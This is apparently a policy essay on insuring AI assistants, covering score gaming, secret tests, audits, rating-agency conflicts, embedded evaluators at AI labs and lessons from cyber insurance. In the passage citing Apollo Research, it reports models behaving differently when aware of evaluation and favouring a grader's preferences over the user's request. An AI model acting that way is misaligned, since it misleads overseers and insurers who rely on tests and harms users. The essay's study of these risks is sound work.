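Once a score sets the premium, a developer can profit by improving the score without improving the product. Some predictors treat hedges such as "I believe" as signs of error, so a developer could train its assistant to stop using them, and customers would lose a useful warning. If the predicted error rate fell from 2% to 1% while the true rate stayed at 2%, the insurer would expect $20,000 in claims but face $40,000.

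Tuning isn't always harmful. A developer that tunes its assistant on thousands of realistic refund questions may make it better at handling refunds. Tuning becomes a problem when the test differs from the work and the developer improves only what the test measures.

A product can also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen deliberately used software that detected official emissions tests, and on the road some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. AI models can behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour in its joint work with OpenAI. It also reports that, as training progressed, models could increasingly favour what a grader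 preferred over what the user had asked for. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives evaluation awareness as one of three reasons why testing only the finished model isn't enough. Apollo sells this kind of expertise, but the concern applies to any insurer that relies on a test done before the policy starts.

An insurer can make gaming harder in three ways, and each has a cost.

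The insurer could test a client's system secretly by sending its questions through the ordinary customer channel. A thousand of them would be hard to spot among a million real queries. But a client that gets a bad score can't check whether the questions were fair, and the client has a copy of the questions once they have passed through its system.

Replacing old test questions with new ones limits the damage from leaks. If a new question with a reliable answer costs $20 to write, 1,000 of them cost $20,000, half of the support assistant's expected annual loss. Sharing them among 100 similar clients reduces the cost to $200 each, but shared questions can't test each company's own refund rules. Keeping some old questions can also reveal that an assistant has been tuned to them. If it gets 5 of 500 old questions wrong and 15 of 500 equally hard new ones, chance alone would produce a gap that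 large in favour of the old questions only about one time in 50.

**Audits of real use.** Grading answers that real customers received avoids the problem of test awareness, because the model was not being tested when it gave them. Grading 900 answers would cost $1,800, as in the previous section's example. If the insurer audited one client in five, the average would be $360 per client. But if gaming the score saves a company $20,000 a year and an audit catches it one year in five, the penalty must exceed $100,000 to deter it, so collecting only the missing $20,000 would not be enough. Audits also require access to private conversations and produce results only after the insurer has taken on the risk.

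Audits look like the best of the three for an assistant that makes frequent, small mistakes. But 900 ordinary conversations will probably contain no example of a rare disaster, so for those the insurer has to go back to tests that the system might recognise as tests.

### Who pays the predictor's maker?

The maker of an error-prediction model may skew the model's estimates to please whoever pays for them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, so an agency that gave a low rating could lose the work to a rival. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later found that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

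The way rating agencies were paid was only one cause of their failure on mortgage securities. They also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, and an agency paid by investors might have made the same mistake. Companies had paid for ratings of their ordinary bonds since the 1970s without a comparable failure. Mortgage securities were different because they were new and complicated, and a few large banks supplied much of the business. AI is also new and complicated, and three providers are behind most deployments.

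Even if every predictor is honest, the developer can bias the prediction by choosing among them. Suppose three firms estimate the support assistant's 2% error rate, each with no bias and a standard error of half a percentage point. If the developer shows the insurer only the lowest estimate, that figure will average about 1.6%. The expected loss then appears to be $31,500 instead of $40,000.

It is better for an insurer to pay for the prediction than for a developer to do so, because an insurer loses money when the estimate is too low. But insurers can still have reasons to want an inaccurate estimate. Trout notes that they may deliberately underprice a new kind of cover to win customers and gather claims data, and that individual underwriters may underprice risks whose claims will arrive after they have moved on. When insurers need a regulator's permission to raise rates, they have an incentive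 to overestimate losses, since a higher predicted loss supports a higher rate.

Florida dealt with that second problem after Hurricane Andrew. In 1995 its legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, whose members include actuaries, a meteorologist, a structural engineer and the state's insurance consumer advocate. The commission publishes standards for the simulation models that insurers use to price storms. Specialists visit each modelling company and inspect the parts of its model that it keeps secret from competitors, and the commission then votes on whether the model meets the standards. Insurers can use a hurricane model to justify their home insurance rates only if the commission has accepted it.

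Insurers still pay modellers, but neither decides whether a model is acceptable. A similar commission for error predictors could inspect a predictor's code and training data in confidence, and test it on graded answers that its maker had never seen. This would also ease the Wisconsin court's concern about secrecy in *Loomis*.

The comparison is limited because a developer can tune its product to an accepted predictor, whereas publishing a hurricane model doesn't affect hurricanes. Florida revises its standards about every two years, by which time most AI models will have been replaced. A commission would therefore do better to approve the procedure for retesting a predictor than to approve one fixed version. The commission would also need protection from politicians who want cheap insurance.

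### One firm that does everything

Some firms set the standard, carry out the audit and arrange the insurance. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, defends this approach on behalf of AIUC, which Dattani and Kvist founded. It argues that an insurer's profit depends on pricing risk accurately, so a lax audit would cost the insurer money. Credit rating agencies did not bear such losses when their ratings turned out to be wrong.

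That defence works well for a firm that pays claims out of its own funds, but less well for one that arranges policies for other insurers and earns a commission. At a hypothetical 15% commission, such a firm earns $9,000 on a $60,000 premium whether claims come to $40,000 or $60,000. It would eventually lose the insurers' trust if claims stayed high, but perhaps only after several years of commissions. If it also had to pay a fifth of the claims, the extra $20,000 would immediately cost it $4,000. A buyer deciding how much to trust a certificate could ask what share of the claims its issuer pays.

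The precedents that Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite also kept testing more separate from selling insurance. Insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products, and in 1959 they set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which developed crash ratings for cars. Both were separate organisations funded by insurers, so neither had to sell a policy to the company whose product it tested.

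### Evaluators inside the AI companies

An evaluator's independence also depends on what it is allowed to see and publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced new terms for outside evaluators in late 2026. These evaluators assess dangerous behaviour and safety practices, not the rate of wrong refunds, but an insurer would have to negotiate many of the same points.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and announces employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Donations fund METR, although AI companies have given it access to their models and credits for running them. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices and that the company can't veto their conclusions. But Anthropic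 can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White refused to give the committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

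OpenAI's terms are narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

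OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Apollo won the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the pilot does not give them the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

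An insurer needs less information than these evaluators to predict a support assistant's errors, because it can work from graded answers without reading internal messages. It also has more leverage, because it can refuse to insure a company that withholds its logs, whereas an evaluator who works by invitation can only object. Redaction would still be a serious problem for a published predictor. Outsiders who see the score but not the evidence have to trust the evaluator's judgement, and other insurers can't tell whether the score would hold for their own clients.

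### Did cyber insurance make companies safer?

Many supporters of AI insurance expect insurers to make AI safer by demanding precautions and charging careless companies more. The US government had the same hope for cyber insurance. In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss how to expand the market, on the theory that companies would improve their security to qualify for cover and get lower premiums.

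*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the cyber insurance market grew but barely improved security. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, which could record whether a company encrypted its data, but not how well. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid the same as before. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers were unprepared and doubled or tripled many premiums.

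Competition helps explain why cyber insurers didn't examine their clients more closely. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff write that many stayed with questionnaires to avoid upsetting clients, who could take their business elsewhere. They expect brokers and clients to put the same pressure on AI insurers. Suppose one insurer requires an audit that costs the client $5,000 in staff time and offers a $4,000 discount in return. The client would save $1,000 by switching to an insurer that sells the same policy at full price without an audit.

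Competition also discourages insurers from helping clients improve. If an insurer spends $15,000 to cut the support assistant's expected claims from $40,000 to $30,000 a year, it needs a year and a half to recover the money. Policies usually last a year, after which a rival that spent nothing can offer the safer client a lower price. Trout accepts this argument and cites evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses.

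Trout disagrees about the current state of cyber insurance. He writes that insurers now scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying only on a yearly form, and that they have come to agree on certain required controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making that control standard. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that insurers require it but doubt they can ensure clients set it up and maintain it properly.

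The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. Insurers began checking login controls for themselves only after the ransomware losses. Trout's own research suggests that this is because insurers can insist on precautions when cover is scarce, but may let standards slip when they are competing hard for customers. That is discouraging for AI insurance, where several start-ups are now competing to build a new market and large losses are still rare.

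Trout also argues that crude prices do some good. If an insurer charged the support assistant's owner six cents a query regardless of the assistant's error rate, the owner would have a reason to avoid unnecessary queries but not to make the remaining answers more accurate. Trout concedes that insurers lose an important tool when premiums don't reflect clients' precautions. He adds that cyber insurance is profitable. This shows that insurers have set premiums high enough overall, but not that their clients suffer fewer attacks.

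Neither side is neutral about the lesson. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports and safety tests instead of waiting for insurers. Trout works for an AI insurer, though he finished the research before he joined and the company didn't fund it. Like Schwarcz and Wolff, he wants compulsory transparency, so the two sides disagree less in practice than their papers' titles suggest.

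Error prediction could help insurers measure each client's risk, which is the step that went wrong in cyber insurance. Cyber attackers adapt to defences, but most of the support assistant's mistakes are accidents, which an insurer can count in a sample of its answers. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that history may be a useful guide in narrow areas where AI has been in use for some time, such as performance guarantees. They are most doubtful about general-purpose agents, deliberate attacks and catastrophes, where there is also the least evidence that error predictors work. Even if the measurement were cheap, insurers would still lose clients by demanding it unless their rivals demanded it too.

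Trout would remove most of the competition between insurers for catastrophe cover. He proposes that governments require the few most advanced AI developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover each, and bar them from buying it from their own subsidiaries. The developers could form a mutual to provide it. A single insurer would keep the benefits of its safety research, but Trout warns that if developers were liable only for falling below the industry's usual standard of care, an insurer covering the whole industry could reduce its payouts by keeping that standard low. Strict liability would remove this incentive, because the mutual would pay for the harm whatever the standard was. Each member would still want a lenient prediction for its own model and strict ones for the other members' models, because it would help pay their claims.
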